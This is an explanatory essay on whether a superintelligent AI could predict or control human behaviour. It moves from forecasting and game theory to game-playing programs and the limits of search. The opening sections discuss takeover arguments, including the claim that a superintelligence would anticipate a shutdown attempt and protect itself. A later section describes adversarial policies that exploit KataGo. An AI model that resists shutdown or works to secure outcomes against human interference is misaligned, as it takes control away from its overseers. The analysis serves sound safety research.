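# Can a powerful AI predict and control every human action?

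## What would it mean to predict or control every human action?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Predicting what other people will do is one of those tasks, and people are only moderately good at it. How much better could a superintelligence be, and could the most capable system possible predict, or even control, what billions of people do?

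Arguments about AI catastrophe often depend on whether a powerful AI could predict and control what people do. Stuart Russell (2019), a computer scientist, wrote in the New York Times that planning to switch off a dangerous superintelligence makes no more sense than planning to play better moves than a superhuman chess or Go program, because the machine will anticipate what people try. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* similarly argues that the machine will already have considered the off switch and taken steps to protect itself.

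Others argue that the danger is small because total foresight is impossible. Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, claims that enormous gains in computing power produce only modest gains in prediction, and that a machine that outsmarts and manipulates humanity therefore "seems unlikely". But he also estimates that finding a better chess move just 5% of the time would win 60–70% of games, which is in slight tension with that conclusion. The Conversation's *Will AI take over?* makes a similar argument from the randomness of quantum physics but does not rule out the danger. The obvious reply, which Sotala makes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, is that even if prediction has limits, nothing shows that humans are already close to them.

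Much of this disagreement runs together abilities that can come apart.

### Four claims about one city

Imagine a city with a million commuters, some of whom drive in on a single main road while others take the train. Someone might claim any of the following about an AI that watches over the city:

1. It can predict what each commuter will do tomorrow. Ana will catch the 7:42, Ben will drive, Chloe will stay at home with a cold.
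2. It can predict what share of them will take the train.
3. It can change what some of them choose, for instance by halving the fare.
4. It can secure an outcome whatever they choose. Let the outcome be an empty road.

Predicting each act is by far the hardest kind of forecast here. Suppose the AI predicts one choice that each of a million commuters will make tomorrow morning. If it is right about any given commuter 99 times in 100, and its mistakes are independent of one another, it will make about 10,000 errors. The chance that it makes none is 0.99 to the millionth power, a decimal with more than 4,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit. To have an even chance of getting every commuter right, the AI could make only about one mistake in every 1.4 million predictions, even though it is predicting just one choice per person on one morning.

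The share of commuters who take the train can be much easier to predict than any one commuter's choice. If each of a million commuters independently takes the train with probability 0.4, the expected number of passengers is 400,000 and the standard deviation (the typical size of the miss) is √(1,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 490. On roughly 95 mornings in 100, the share will fall between 39.9% and 40.1%. Yet an AI that knew only this probability would have nothing useful to tell Ben's wife about whether Ben will take the train. The narrow range also depends on commuters choosing independently, which they don't when a storm or a strike affects everyone at once.

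Changing choices is a different ability, measured by comparing what people do with the cheap fare to what they would have done without it. If the fare cut raises the train's share from 40% to 43%, it has added 30,000 passengers. The operator can measure this effect without making a forecast or knowing which commuters switched. It could halve the fare at randomly chosen stations, then compare passenger numbers there with those at the other stations.

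Finer control over a particular person does require better prediction. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that manipulating someone is easier if the manipulator can predict how that person will respond to anything they see or hear, so unpredictability makes "precise, long-term control" of that person harder. That seems right, but it applies to steering Ben, and the fare cut did not target him individually.

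In the case of the empty road, the AI has concrete barriers lowered across every entrance before dawn. It doesn't need to know Ana's plans, the train's usual share or the effect of fares on demand, because the road will be empty if the barriers hold.

To see why, let *c* be the full list of what the million commuters do, *a* be what the AI does, and *R*(*a*, *c*) be the resulting state of the road.

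- To predict each act is to know *c*.
- To predict the share is to know one average taken over *c*.
- To change choices is to have two actions, *a* and *a′*, that lead to different lists.
- To secure the empty road is to have some *a* for which *R*(*a*, *c*) is "empty" for every possible *c*.

If an AI has an action that works for every *c*, learning which *c* will occur doesn't help it with the road.

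Securing an outcome is still not easy, because "every possible *c*" includes the commuter who brings a bulldozer. The AI must know a good deal about what people *can* do and have the means to block it. Russell's warning is best read as making this point, since anticipating all the ways somebody could interfere means covering their options, which is a different task from forecasting which one they will pick. The difficulty also depends on the outcome. Barriers can empty a road, but they can't fill a train, because several hundred people would have to board it. Even an empty road is only one fact about the city. Controlling *every* human action would mean fixing every entry in the list *c*, and barriers leave commuters free to do anything else they like.

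In a comment on the LessWrong essay *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, a reader made the general point that the more control someone has over outcomes, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts. Someone can also predict an outcome without being able to control it. In the 1750s the mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated when Halley's comet would next pass the sun, but he had no way to change its path.

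Someone can also predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. An ordinary player cannot predict Stockfish's next move, since that would require playing as well as Stockfish, but can predict with great confidence who will win. The example concerns people predicting a machine, so it does not show that a machine could predict people.

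### Predictions that are probabilities

"Ben will drive tomorrow" is a prediction, and so is "there is a 70% chance that Ben will drive tomorrow". Sceptics who say human behaviour can't be predicted often have only the first kind in mind. The second kind is better for many purposes because it also shows how much to trust the prediction.

A single morning cannot show whether 70% was the right number, so the usual test is calibration across many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. If the AI gives each of 10,000 commuters a 70% chance of driving, about 7,000 of them should drive.

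A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still know little about what any particular person will do. Suppose 40% of a city's one million commuters take the train on a typical day. A forecaster who gives every commuter a 40% chance of taking it is calibrated but can't tell which of them will. A better-informed forecaster gives 400,000 commuters an 85% chance and the other 600,000 a 10% chance, and those percentages of each group do take the train. This forecaster is also calibrated and expects the same total of 400,000 passengers, but knows much more about who they will be. A standard score for such forecasts squares the gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 for taking the train, 0 for not) and averages the results. The uniform forecast scores 0.24 and the informed one 0.105. Lower is better, and a score of zero would require certainty about everyone and no mistakes.

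How close to zero any forecaster could bring the uncertainty depends on whether it comes from the forecaster's ignorance or from the world itself. If Ben decides by tossing a coin, and nobody can predict how it will land, 50% is the best forecast anyone can give, however intelligent they are. If he decides by a habit nobody has noticed, a better observer could forecast his choice more accurately.

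### Laplace's calculator

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace believed that all such uncertainty comes from the forecaster's lack of knowledge. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902) is the classic statement of this view. In it, he wrote that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference between them comes from human ignorance. He thought probability depends partly on people's ignorance and partly on their knowledge.

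He illustrates this with three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white. The contents never change, but someone who knows only that much should put the chance of drawing a black ball from urn C at one third. Someone who learns that urn A holds white balls should say one half, and someone who learns that A and B both hold white balls should be certain of drawing black from C.

Laplace takes this to its limit by imagining an intelligence for which "nothing would be uncertain" and the future would be as plain as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. He included people in this, saying that even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it. The demon would therefore know the whole lives of Ana, Ben and Chloe, including tomorrow's commute.

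The calculator he describes must know every force at work in nature. It must also know the exact state of everything that exists at one instant, which for the commuters includes each brain, the weather, the signalling equipment and the virus that Chloe is about to catch. Finally, it must have enough computing power to work out the consequences.

Laplace's picture also requires the calculator to be outside the system it predicts, though he does not mention this. If the calculator is inside the city, it must also predict its own workings and the effects of anything it announces. For example, if it posts "Ben will drive" on a screen at the end of Ben's street, Ben may take the train out of spite.

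No real system comes near these conditions, and Laplace himself thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence. Steven Pinker (2018), in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, directly contrasts such an intelligence with AI, arguing that a real knower has to learn about a messy world by engaging with it, one domain at a time. Heninger and Johnson stress that in a chaotic system, even an almost exact starting point soon stops yielding an almost exact forecast, because tiny errors grow exponentially. These are strong reasons to doubt that every act can be predicted, but much weaker reasons to doubt control through the barriers on the road, which never depended on such a calculator.

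### The vocabulary of games

Laplace's calculator only observes, but when an AI acts among people, they respond to what it does. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define a game as a formal description of a strategic situation that specifies the players, what each can do, what each knows, and how much each values the possible outcomes.

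A *game tree* is a branching diagram of every sequence of moves a game allows. Suppose the city first either opens or closes the road, and a driver then either goes by car or takes the train. The tree splits in two, and each branch splits in two again, giving four endings.

The *branching factor* is the average number of moves available at each point of the tree. In the road game it is two. A game with a branching factor of *b* that lasts *d* moves has about *b*^*d* possible courses. Over ten moves, two options per move give 1,024 possible courses, and twenty options per move give about ten trillion.

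A game has *perfect information* if players move one at a time and each sees everything that has happened so far. A driver who can see whether the road is open before leaving home has perfect information. A game has *imperfect information* if some facts are hidden from some players. A driver who must leave before learning about the road has to make the same choice whether it is open or closed.

People often mention Go and poker together as games that computers have mastered, but only Go has perfect information. Both Go players can see every stone, and the difficulty comes from the number of possible continuations. In poker, each player holds cards that the others cannot see. A game can also involve luck without hiding anything. In backgammon, for example, both players see every dice roll and every piece.

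A *strategy* is a complete plan, with a choice for every decision the player might face. "If the road is open, drive; if it is closed, take the train" is one of four strategies for the driver who can see the road. Knowing someone's strategy therefore means knowing more than their next act, because a strategy includes what they would do in situations that never arise.

A *mixed strategy* is a rule for choosing among actions at random, with fixed probabilities. For example, a ticket inspector might toss a coin each morning to decide between the station's north and south gates.

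A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose a fare dodger also picks a gate each morning, without seeing where the inspector is. The inspector scores 1 if they pick the same gate and −1 if they do not, and the dodger scores the opposite. If the inspector stands at the north gate with probability *p*, the inspector's average score is 2*p* − 1 when the dodger goes north and 1 − 2*p* when the dodger goes south. If *p* is 0.7, a dodger who notices the habit goes south every day, and the inspector averages −0.4. The dodger has nothing to exploit only when *p* is one half, because both averages are then zero. The same reasoning applies to the dodger, so in the only equilibrium both choose each gate with probability one half. Encyclopedia.com's *Game Theory* works through the same game with heads and tails.

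Neither player can predict the other here, yet the inspector can still count on an average of zero against any dodger. This guarantee has the same form as the barriers on the road, but it holds only on average and secures only a draw. In a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium strategy guarantees an average payoff that no opponent can lower. Most dealings between people are not zero-sum, and in those an equilibrium strategy may guarantee much less. Turocy and von Stengel describe an internet provider who can offer good or bad service and a customer who can sign up, with the right to cancel, or stay away. Good service with a signed contract is an equilibrium, and so is bad service with no contract. Both sides prefer the first, but an observer cannot tell from the definition of equilibrium alone which will occur.

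## How do programs win games too large to search completely?

A Go player chooses among about 250 legal moves a turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible games. A computer that had examined a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36. Yet a program beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and the best programs' lead over human players has grown since.

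Game programs search only a small fraction of the possible futures of a board game, and most of them contain no model of the particular person they are playing. Their success therefore doesn't show that a powerful enough AI could work through the possible futures of a city.

### Pruning that never changes the answer

A chess player has about 35 possible moves each turn, so looking 10 moves ahead (five by each side) means checking 35^10, or 2.8 × 10^15, lines of play. A program that checked a billion lines a second would take about a month to choose one move.

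The classic way to use those lines is minimax search. Where the search stops, an evaluation function scores each position, for example by counting each side's remaining pieces. The program then works back up the tree, giving each position the highest score among the positions directly below it if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) traces the idea to Turochamp, a chess program that Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote in 1948.

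Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer from fewer lines. Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the evaluation function would give these scores, where higher is better for White:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies |
|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 6 |
| B | 2, 8, 9 |
| C | 4, 7, 5 |

The program evaluates all three replies to A and finds that Black can hold White to 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so Black can hold White to 2 or less after B. White can already get 3 from A, so the program rejects B without evaluating the other two replies, the 8 and the 9. It would reject B even if they were 800 and 900. The program then evaluates all three replies to C and finds that Black can hold White to 4, so White plays C after seven evaluations instead of nine.

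If the program had started with C, it would have needed only five evaluations, because one reply to A (the 3) and one reply to B (the 2) would have been enough to reject both. The saving grows quickly with depth. If the program always tries the best move first, a search of depth *d* (for even *d*) needs only 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1 evaluations instead of *b*^*d*. For chess at 10 moves that is about 10^8, which takes a tenth of a second instead of a month. Real programs get only part of this saving because they don't know in advance which move is best, so they guess the order from shallower searches.

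The program has found a minimum of 4 for White without predicting Black's move. The minimum holds whichever reply Black picks, just as the barriers kept the road empty whichever commuters turned up. If Black blunders, White gets 7. But the minimum is only as reliable as the evaluation function, which scores the positions at the bottom of the search.

### Learned judgement in place of search

Alpha-beta isn't enough for Go, because searching ten moves ahead would still take about 2 × 10^12 evaluations, even with perfect move ordering. Programmers also never found a good formula for judging who is ahead. Counting pieces gives a rough guide in chess, but in Go all stones are alike, and a stone's worth depends on the stones around it.

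AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, relied on two neural networks instead. Its *policy network* takes a position and gives each legal move a probability of being the right one. Its *value network* takes a position and estimates the chance of winning from there. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to grow a small, lopsided tree, one round at a time:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising move at each point until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
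2. It adds that position to the tree, and the policy network assigns probabilities to the moves from there.
3. The value network estimates the chance of winning.
4. The program passes this estimate back up the path and updates the average for every move along it.

"Most promising" has a definition. In the usual version, the program picks the move with the highest *Q* + *cP*√*N*/(1 + *n*). Here *Q* is the average result so far for the player to move, *P* is the policy network's probability, *n* is how often the program has tried this move, *N* is how often it has tried all the moves from this position together, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours moves that the policy network likes and the search has neglected. After 16 rounds, with *c* set to 1, the figures might be:

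| Move | *P* | *n* | *Q* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In the next round, the program explores B. If the value network rates the new position at only 0.43, B's average drops to 0.53 and its total to 0.71, and the program returns to A in the round after that. When time runs out, the program typically plays the move it has tried most often.

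The policy network cuts the width of the tree. If it puts nearly all its probability on five moves instead of 250, looking ten moves ahead means considering about 10 million lines instead of 10^24. The value network cuts the depth, because the program can stop after ten or twenty moves instead of playing on to the end. The program then uses the running averages to decide which of the remaining lines to spend more time on. As a result, it searches only a tiny fraction of the full tree. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo, the strongest current Go program, can weigh about 26,000 variations in 20 seconds.

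AlphaGo's policy network began by imitating human experts. Its successor AlphaZero started from random play and learned from games against itself instead of human games. It trained its network to predict both the moves its search ended up preferring and the eventual winner. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from.

Unlike alpha-beta pruning, these cuts come with no proof that they leave the search's result unchanged. The search may never find the winning move if the policy network gives it a probability close to zero or the value network scores the resulting position wrongly.

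A program that plays better than any human can still lose if its opponent starts with an advantage. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, worth roughly 18 points. He had said beforehand that beating an AI in an even game is "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought even six stones might be necessary. The two stones left Shin little room for error, and he lost the first game after his estimated chance of winning had passed 99%. He had studied KataGo for months, though, and in the second game he anticipated its opening. He played more than 50 moves without a mistake in one of the long sequences that such programs favour, which settled a quarter of the board.

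### Why hidden cards break ordinary search

All of this assumes that a position has a value, but in games with hidden information it may not have one. A simplified version of poker shows why.

Two players each put one chip in the pot. The first draws either an ace or a queen, with equal chances, and keeps it hidden. The second holds a king, and both know it. The first player can check or bet one more chip. After a check, they compare cards and the higher one takes the pot. After a bet, the second player can fold and lose one chip, or match the bet and compare cards with two chips each at stake.

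The value of the second player's position after a bet depends on *q*, the chance that the bettor holds the queen. Calling earns 2*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 4*q* − 2, and folding earns −1. If the first player never bluffs, *q* is 0 and calling loses two chips. If the first player bets with every card, *q* is one half and calling breaks even. The king, the pot and the bet are the same in both cases, but the value of calling changes because of what the first player would have done with the other card.

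*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that hidden information creates. In chess, the right move is the one that leads to the most valuable position. With hidden information, a decision's value also depends on how the players acted earlier and how they would have acted in situations that never arose, because both affect what the hidden cards are likely to be. A value network given only what is on the table therefore lacks some of the information required to estimate that value.

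In the solution to the toy game, the first player always bets the ace and bluffs with the queen one time in three. This makes *q* one quarter, so the second player averages −1 whether they call or fold. The second player calls two bets in three, which makes bluffing and checking equally good for a first player holding the queen. The first player's strategy earns an average of a third of a chip per hand whatever the second player does.

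Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, finds such frequencies by self-play. For each option at each decision, the program keeps a running total of *regret*, which is how much more that option would have earned than the current strategy did. In the next round, it chooses each option that has a positive total with a probability proportional to that total.

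The program starts with every choice at 50–50. When the player holding the queen bluffs, the opponent calls half the time, so bluffing earns ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −0.5, while checking earns −1. The 50–50 strategy averages −0.75. The regret is therefore +0.25 for bluffing and −0.25 for checking, so in round two the program always bluffs with the queen.

The program also updates the other player's strategy. In round one, half the bets came from queens, so calling earned 0 and folding earned −1. The player with the king therefore always calls in round two. Now a bluff earns −2 and checking still earns −1. Checking would have earned 1 more than the round-two strategy of always bluffing, so the program adds 1 to the total for checking and 0 to the total for bluffing. The totals are now 0.25 for bluffing and 0.75 for checking, so the program bluffs a quarter of the time in round three.

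The full method also weights each regret by how likely chance and the opponent are to bring the game to that decision. With the queen this weight is always one half, so it doesn't change the proportions. The strategies keep swinging from round to round, but in a two-player zero-sum game their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. In this game the equilibrium is to bluff a third of the time and call two thirds of the time, and the program approaches it without ever studying a real opponent.

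### Solving a smaller game, then solving again

CFR has to visit every decision, and real poker has too many for that. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) puts Texas hold'em at 10^164 possible states. Poker programs therefore relied for years on abstraction, which treats many similar situations as one.

Some card abstraction loses no information. A player's two private cards in hold'em can form 1,326 combinations, but before any shared cards appear the suits are interchangeable, so 169 kinds of hand are enough. Later in the hand, programs group hands with similar prospects, which loses information. Bet abstraction similarly limits the bet sizes a program considers, perhaps to half the pot, the whole pot and everything the player has.

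Opponents can make bets that the program's abstraction leaves out. Suppose the pot is $100, the abstraction includes only bets of $50 and $100, and an opponent bets $74. If the program rounds this down to $50, it will call with hands that win about 25% of the time, which is the break-even point for a $50 bet. The break-even point for a $74 bet is nearly 30%, so those calls lose money on average, and an opponent who works out the rounding rule can exploit this repeatedly.

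The remedy was to solve the game again during play, using the bet the opponent actually made. DeepStack and Libratus did this in two-player no-limit hold'em, and Pluribus extended it to tables with more players. DeepStack re-solved at every decision, looking a short way ahead and then using a value network. The network's inputs included the cards on the table and the probability of each possible private hand for both players. Libratus computed a coarse strategy for the whole game in advance, then worked out finer strategies for the later stages when play reached them.

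Re-solving one part of a game in isolation can produce a bad strategy for the whole game, as the toy game shows. Suppose a program re-solves only the king's decision after a bet and assumes that one bet in four is a bluff. Calling and folding both earn −1 on average, so "always fold" is a correct solution to that small problem. But if the program always folds, the first player can bluff with every queen. Safe re-solving therefore limits how much the opponent could gain, with each possible hidden hand, by steering the game into the part that the program is re-solving.

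These methods work in poker because players hide relatively little information. Zhang and Sandholm calculate that in two-player hold'em, the players must jointly consider at most about 1.6 million possible deals, which fit easily in a computer's memory. Stratego, a board game in which each side arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the other cannot see, has more than 10^33 possible piece configurations. Google DeepMind (2022) said game-tree search did not scale well enough for Stratego, and its program DeepNash did not use it. DeepNash reached the top three on a large online Stratego site but remained behind the best humans.

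### Three recent programs

Ataraxos, the Stratego program that Sokota and colleagues built, reintroduced search. One network chooses moves and predicts results, and it learned entirely from 163 million games against itself. A second network places the pieces before the game starts. A third, the belief network, learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see, because self-play games record what those pieces are. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out the candidate moves in each, and raises the probability of playing the moves that did best.

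Training Ataraxos took one week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, plus four days on four of them for the belief network. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) puts the cost at under $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. In a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history, Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. It won 38 of another 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

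During the three-week series, Niemeijer could look for weaknesses between games, knowing that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. The program's belief network estimates the opponent's hidden pieces as if Ataraxos itself had played that side, rather than predicting what Niemeijer would do. Ataraxos seems to have won despite an inaccurate model of him because its own strategy was so hard to exploit.

Unpredictability was part of that strategy. During training, Sokota and colleagues penalised the networks for settling on a few moves too early, and found that relaxing the penalty too fast often left the program easy to exploit. Playing Stratego well requires a lot of randomness, which is also why good players lose to weaker ones more often than in chess.

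Obscuro, from Zhang and Sandholm, plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. The program keeps a complete list of the positions consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million. It samples no more than a few hundred of them and builds a small game tree from the sample. It then alternates between improving the strategies with a fast variant of CFR and adding new positions to the tree. The ordinary chess engine Stockfish evaluates the positions at the bottom of the tree.

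The hard part is that each player must reason about what the other knows. Chains of reasoning such as "I think that you think that I think" can link positions that look entirely unrelated, and in this game the linked sets can contain 10^18 positions. Obscuro shortens the chain by dropping a position when it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this can discard relevant positions, but it worked well enough in practice. On consumer hardware, Obscuro beat the top-ranked human 16–4 and players of mixed strength 97–3.

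The third program does not search during play. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play an online war game in which two players move armies around a foggy map and try to capture each other's base. Both players move at the same time, twice a second. The network learned simply by playing against itself, with only wins and losses as the reward. After each batch of games, training made the moves that had turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. A network that starts with random moves almost never finds the enemy base, so Straka and colleagues first placed the bases a few steps apart and then gradually moved them to full distance. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

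The network appears to have learned to infer information hidden from it. In self-play games, after the two sides had met but before the enemy base was visible, Straka and colleagues compared the focus of one internal component with the base's true location. The component focused on the right block of the map 32% of the time, against 1.6% for a random guess, and on that block or a neighbouring one 79% of the time. This looks like an inference drawn partly from the absence of an attack, though they don't claim that the component drives the agent's moves.

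The agent held first place in the public rankings for ten weeks and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Straka and colleagues reasonably call that superhuman. But it lost about a quarter of its games against the best player, and opponents in the lowest rating band won 40 of 346. At its rate against the best player, its chance of winning ten games in a row would be about 5%. A program can be clearly the best in the world and still be unlikely to win every time, which matters for any argument that requires a superintelligence to win a long series of contests with people.

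### Does more search keep helping?

Even if winning depends on searching well, a vastly larger computer may not win by a vastly larger margin. The 2020 paper *Limits of the Technological Singularity* offers an experiment as evidence.

In the paper, Guinn produced 100 different positions by having Stockfish play itself for 20 moves each time. Stockfish then chose a move in each position under a limit on how many positions it could examine, which Guinn repeatedly doubled. He compared its choices with the three best moves according to a search of 2^34 positions (about 17 billion), which ran for around four hours. Agreement rose steeply at first and then flattened. Stockfish was as likely to pick one of those three moves after examining 2^23 positions (about 8 million) as after 2^30 (about a billion). Beyond about 2^19 positions, each doubling changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time.

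The result is interesting, but it is weaker evidence for Guinn's view than it looks.

Agreement with a deeper search by the same engine is an imperfect measure of playing strength. A third-best move counts as agreement even if it throws away a win, and a disagreement between two equally good moves doesn't weaken play. The deeper search can also be wrong. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a blocked position that people easily recognise as a draw, because White's extra pieces have no way through. Stockfish rates it as winning for White until somebody plays the moves out. A shallower search that made the same mistake would be counted as correct.

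Even a 5% difference adds up over a whole game. In a 40-move game, a player who chooses differently 5% of the time makes two different moves on average, and at least one in 87% of games. If those moves are better, they can decide the result, which is why Guinn himself puts the winning rate at 60–70%. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects more broadly that a small advantage in intelligence can bring large benefits, which arguments from diminishing returns leave out.

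A more direct test is to let a program play against a copy of itself that has less time to think. Zhang and Sandholm did this with Obscuro, in matches of 10,000 games. When they doubled the time from a sixteenth of a second to an eighth, the copy with more time scored 56.4% of the points. Doubling it from 8 seconds to 16 gave 52.3%, a smaller advantage but still an advantage. If the gains from all eight doublings add up in the way that chess ratings assume, the copy with 256 times as long to think would score about 80% against the one with the least time, which is also what Obscuro scored against the best human.

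Guinn's curve may also be flat because there is little room left to improve at chess. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) cites an estimate that perfect play would have a rating of about 3600, with AlphaZero at perhaps 3500. On those figures, AlphaZero would score about 36% against a perfect player, and no amount of intelligence could do much better. Extra thinking may not stop helping at the same point in persuasion or military planning, where nobody knows what perfect play looks like or how far people are from it.

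### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

Surprisingly, these programs can lose to an opponent that doesn't play well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent program trained to find mistakes made by the Go program KataGo. In its main attack, called the cyclic attack, the opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and loses a huge number of stones at once.

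More search did not reliably stop the attack, which could beat KataGo even when the program ran 10 million rounds of tree search per move, hundreds of times the 26,000 variations that it reportedly weighed against Shin. A strong Go player who co-wrote the paper learned the method and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs convincingly.

The weakness probably comes from the shortcuts that make Go tractable. The networks learn mainly from games between copies of the same program. If neither copy builds such rings, the networks get little training in judging them, and the search then spends its millions of rounds on lines that the networks have misjudged. KataGo can therefore defeat nearly everything a strong player would try and still misjudge positions that strong players rarely reach. This counts against the claim that a superintelligence would anticipate everything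 people might do to stop it, though a future system may not share KataGo's particular weakness.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how well that worked. A retrained attacking program won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which searched 4,096 rounds per move. The developer added more examples in February 2024. Another retrained attacker then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, which searched 65,536 rounds per move. The lower win rates suggest that the defence made attacks harder, but it had not removed the weakness. The new attacks put differently shaped groups inside the ring, and according to the paper, a human can easily handle all of them.

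## How does the real world differ from Go and poker?

A Go program starts with the complete rules, a list of legal moves, an exact simulator to practise in, a single opponent whose goal it knows, and a definite end with a winner. Nobody can give any of these to an AI acting among people. Researchers have found substitutes for most of them, but each substitute introduces errors that a Go program never has to deal with.

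### Rules and legal moves

The rules of Go determine exactly what the board will look like after any move. No such rules cover a fare cut, so an AI has to learn a *world model* from data to predict what will follow from an action in a given situation. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) searched with a model it had learned, and it matched AlphaZero at Go and chess. But it learned from millions of real games, where it could check its predictions against what happened.

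Small errors add up when a model builds each prediction on the previous one. If the model has a 1% chance of going badly wrong at each step, it has a 90% chance of still being on track after 10 steps, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500.

Searching more plans can make the problem worse. The planner picks the plan that scores best in the model, and a plan can score well because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose every plan is worth zero, and the model's estimates are randomly off by about one point in either direction. The top score among 10 plans will average about 1.5, among 1,000 about 3.2, and among a million about 4.9. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber saw something like this in 2018, when they trained an agent inside a learned model of a game about dodging fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing, but it didn't work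 in the real game.

The world also has no list of legal moves. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible hundred-word messages, which is more than the number of possible games of Go, and sending a message is only one kind of action. Most of those messages are gibberish, so many AI systems use a language model to generate a few sensible actions. The language model does the same job as AlphaGo's policy network and has the same weakness, since the search excludes any action that the model leaves out.

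Language models also propose actions that aren't available. In 2022 Google researchers gave several of them a request for help with a spilled drink, and one suggested a vacuum cleaner, which was no use to the kitchen robot they were working with. The researchers solved this by scoring a fixed list of the robot's skills, multiplying the language model's rating of each skill by the estimated chance that the robot could carry it out. This works well, but only because it limits the robot to a fixed list, like the legal moves in a game. People aren't limited to such a list, and can respond in ways that the rules of Go don't allow, such as cutting off the electricity.

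### Goals, players and endings

A Go program can be built on the assumption that its opponent wants to win. In the real world, an AI usually has to infer people's goals from what they do, and the same behaviour can fit several goals. Ben may drive every day because trains are expensive, or because he drops his daughter at school on the way. A fare cut might change his mind in the first case but probably not in the second. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that, in the extreme case, any behaviour is consistent with someone who is indifferent between all outcomes. An AI could play safe by treating everyone as an enemy, as minimax does, but then it would miss the gains from cooperating.

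An equilibrium strategy also loses its guarantee when a program has more than one opponent, or when an opponent's loss is not always the program's gain. If two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, but they will collide if each follows a different one. With three or more players, some can also gang up on the rest. A program can still do very well without a guarantee against this, as Pluribus did when it beat professionals at six-player poker. But the rules of poker forbid collusion, and no such rule applies to a city's commuters.

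A game of Go ends, and the program learns from the final score. A city has no final score, so somebody has to choose a measure and a date, such as train ticket sales up to the end of March. A plan that fills the trains in March by skipping track maintenance would look excellent. A later date would expose the problem, but the AI would have to wait longer to find out whether its actions had worked.

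### Practice

An AI could practice on only one morning a day in the city, so it would need about 446,000 years to get as many practice mornings as the Stratego program Ataraxos had practice games.

People may be bad at predicting people partly because they get too little practice. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose experts perform well, including weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges, and professions whose experts perform badly, including parole officers, personnel selectors, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Most of those in the second group judge people for a living. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while a parole officer may wait years to find out and never learns what would have happened to the prisoners who stayed in jail. Poor human performance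 in these jobs is therefore weak evidence that people are unpredictable in principle.

A superintelligence would be short of feedback too, but much less so for small, common events. OpenAI's products have around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A system with that many users could try two wordings of a request and compare the responses within minutes. It couldn't run such tests on rare events like coups, so it would have to practise in a simulation, which would contain the errors of its world model.

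### Counting the outcomes

Suppose each of 8 billion people makes one yes-or-no choice. Each person's choice doubles the number of possible combinations, so there are 2^(8 × 10^9) of them, or about 10^(2.4 billion). Written out, that number would fill about 800,000 pages, while the number of possible Go games, 10^360, would fill only a few lines.

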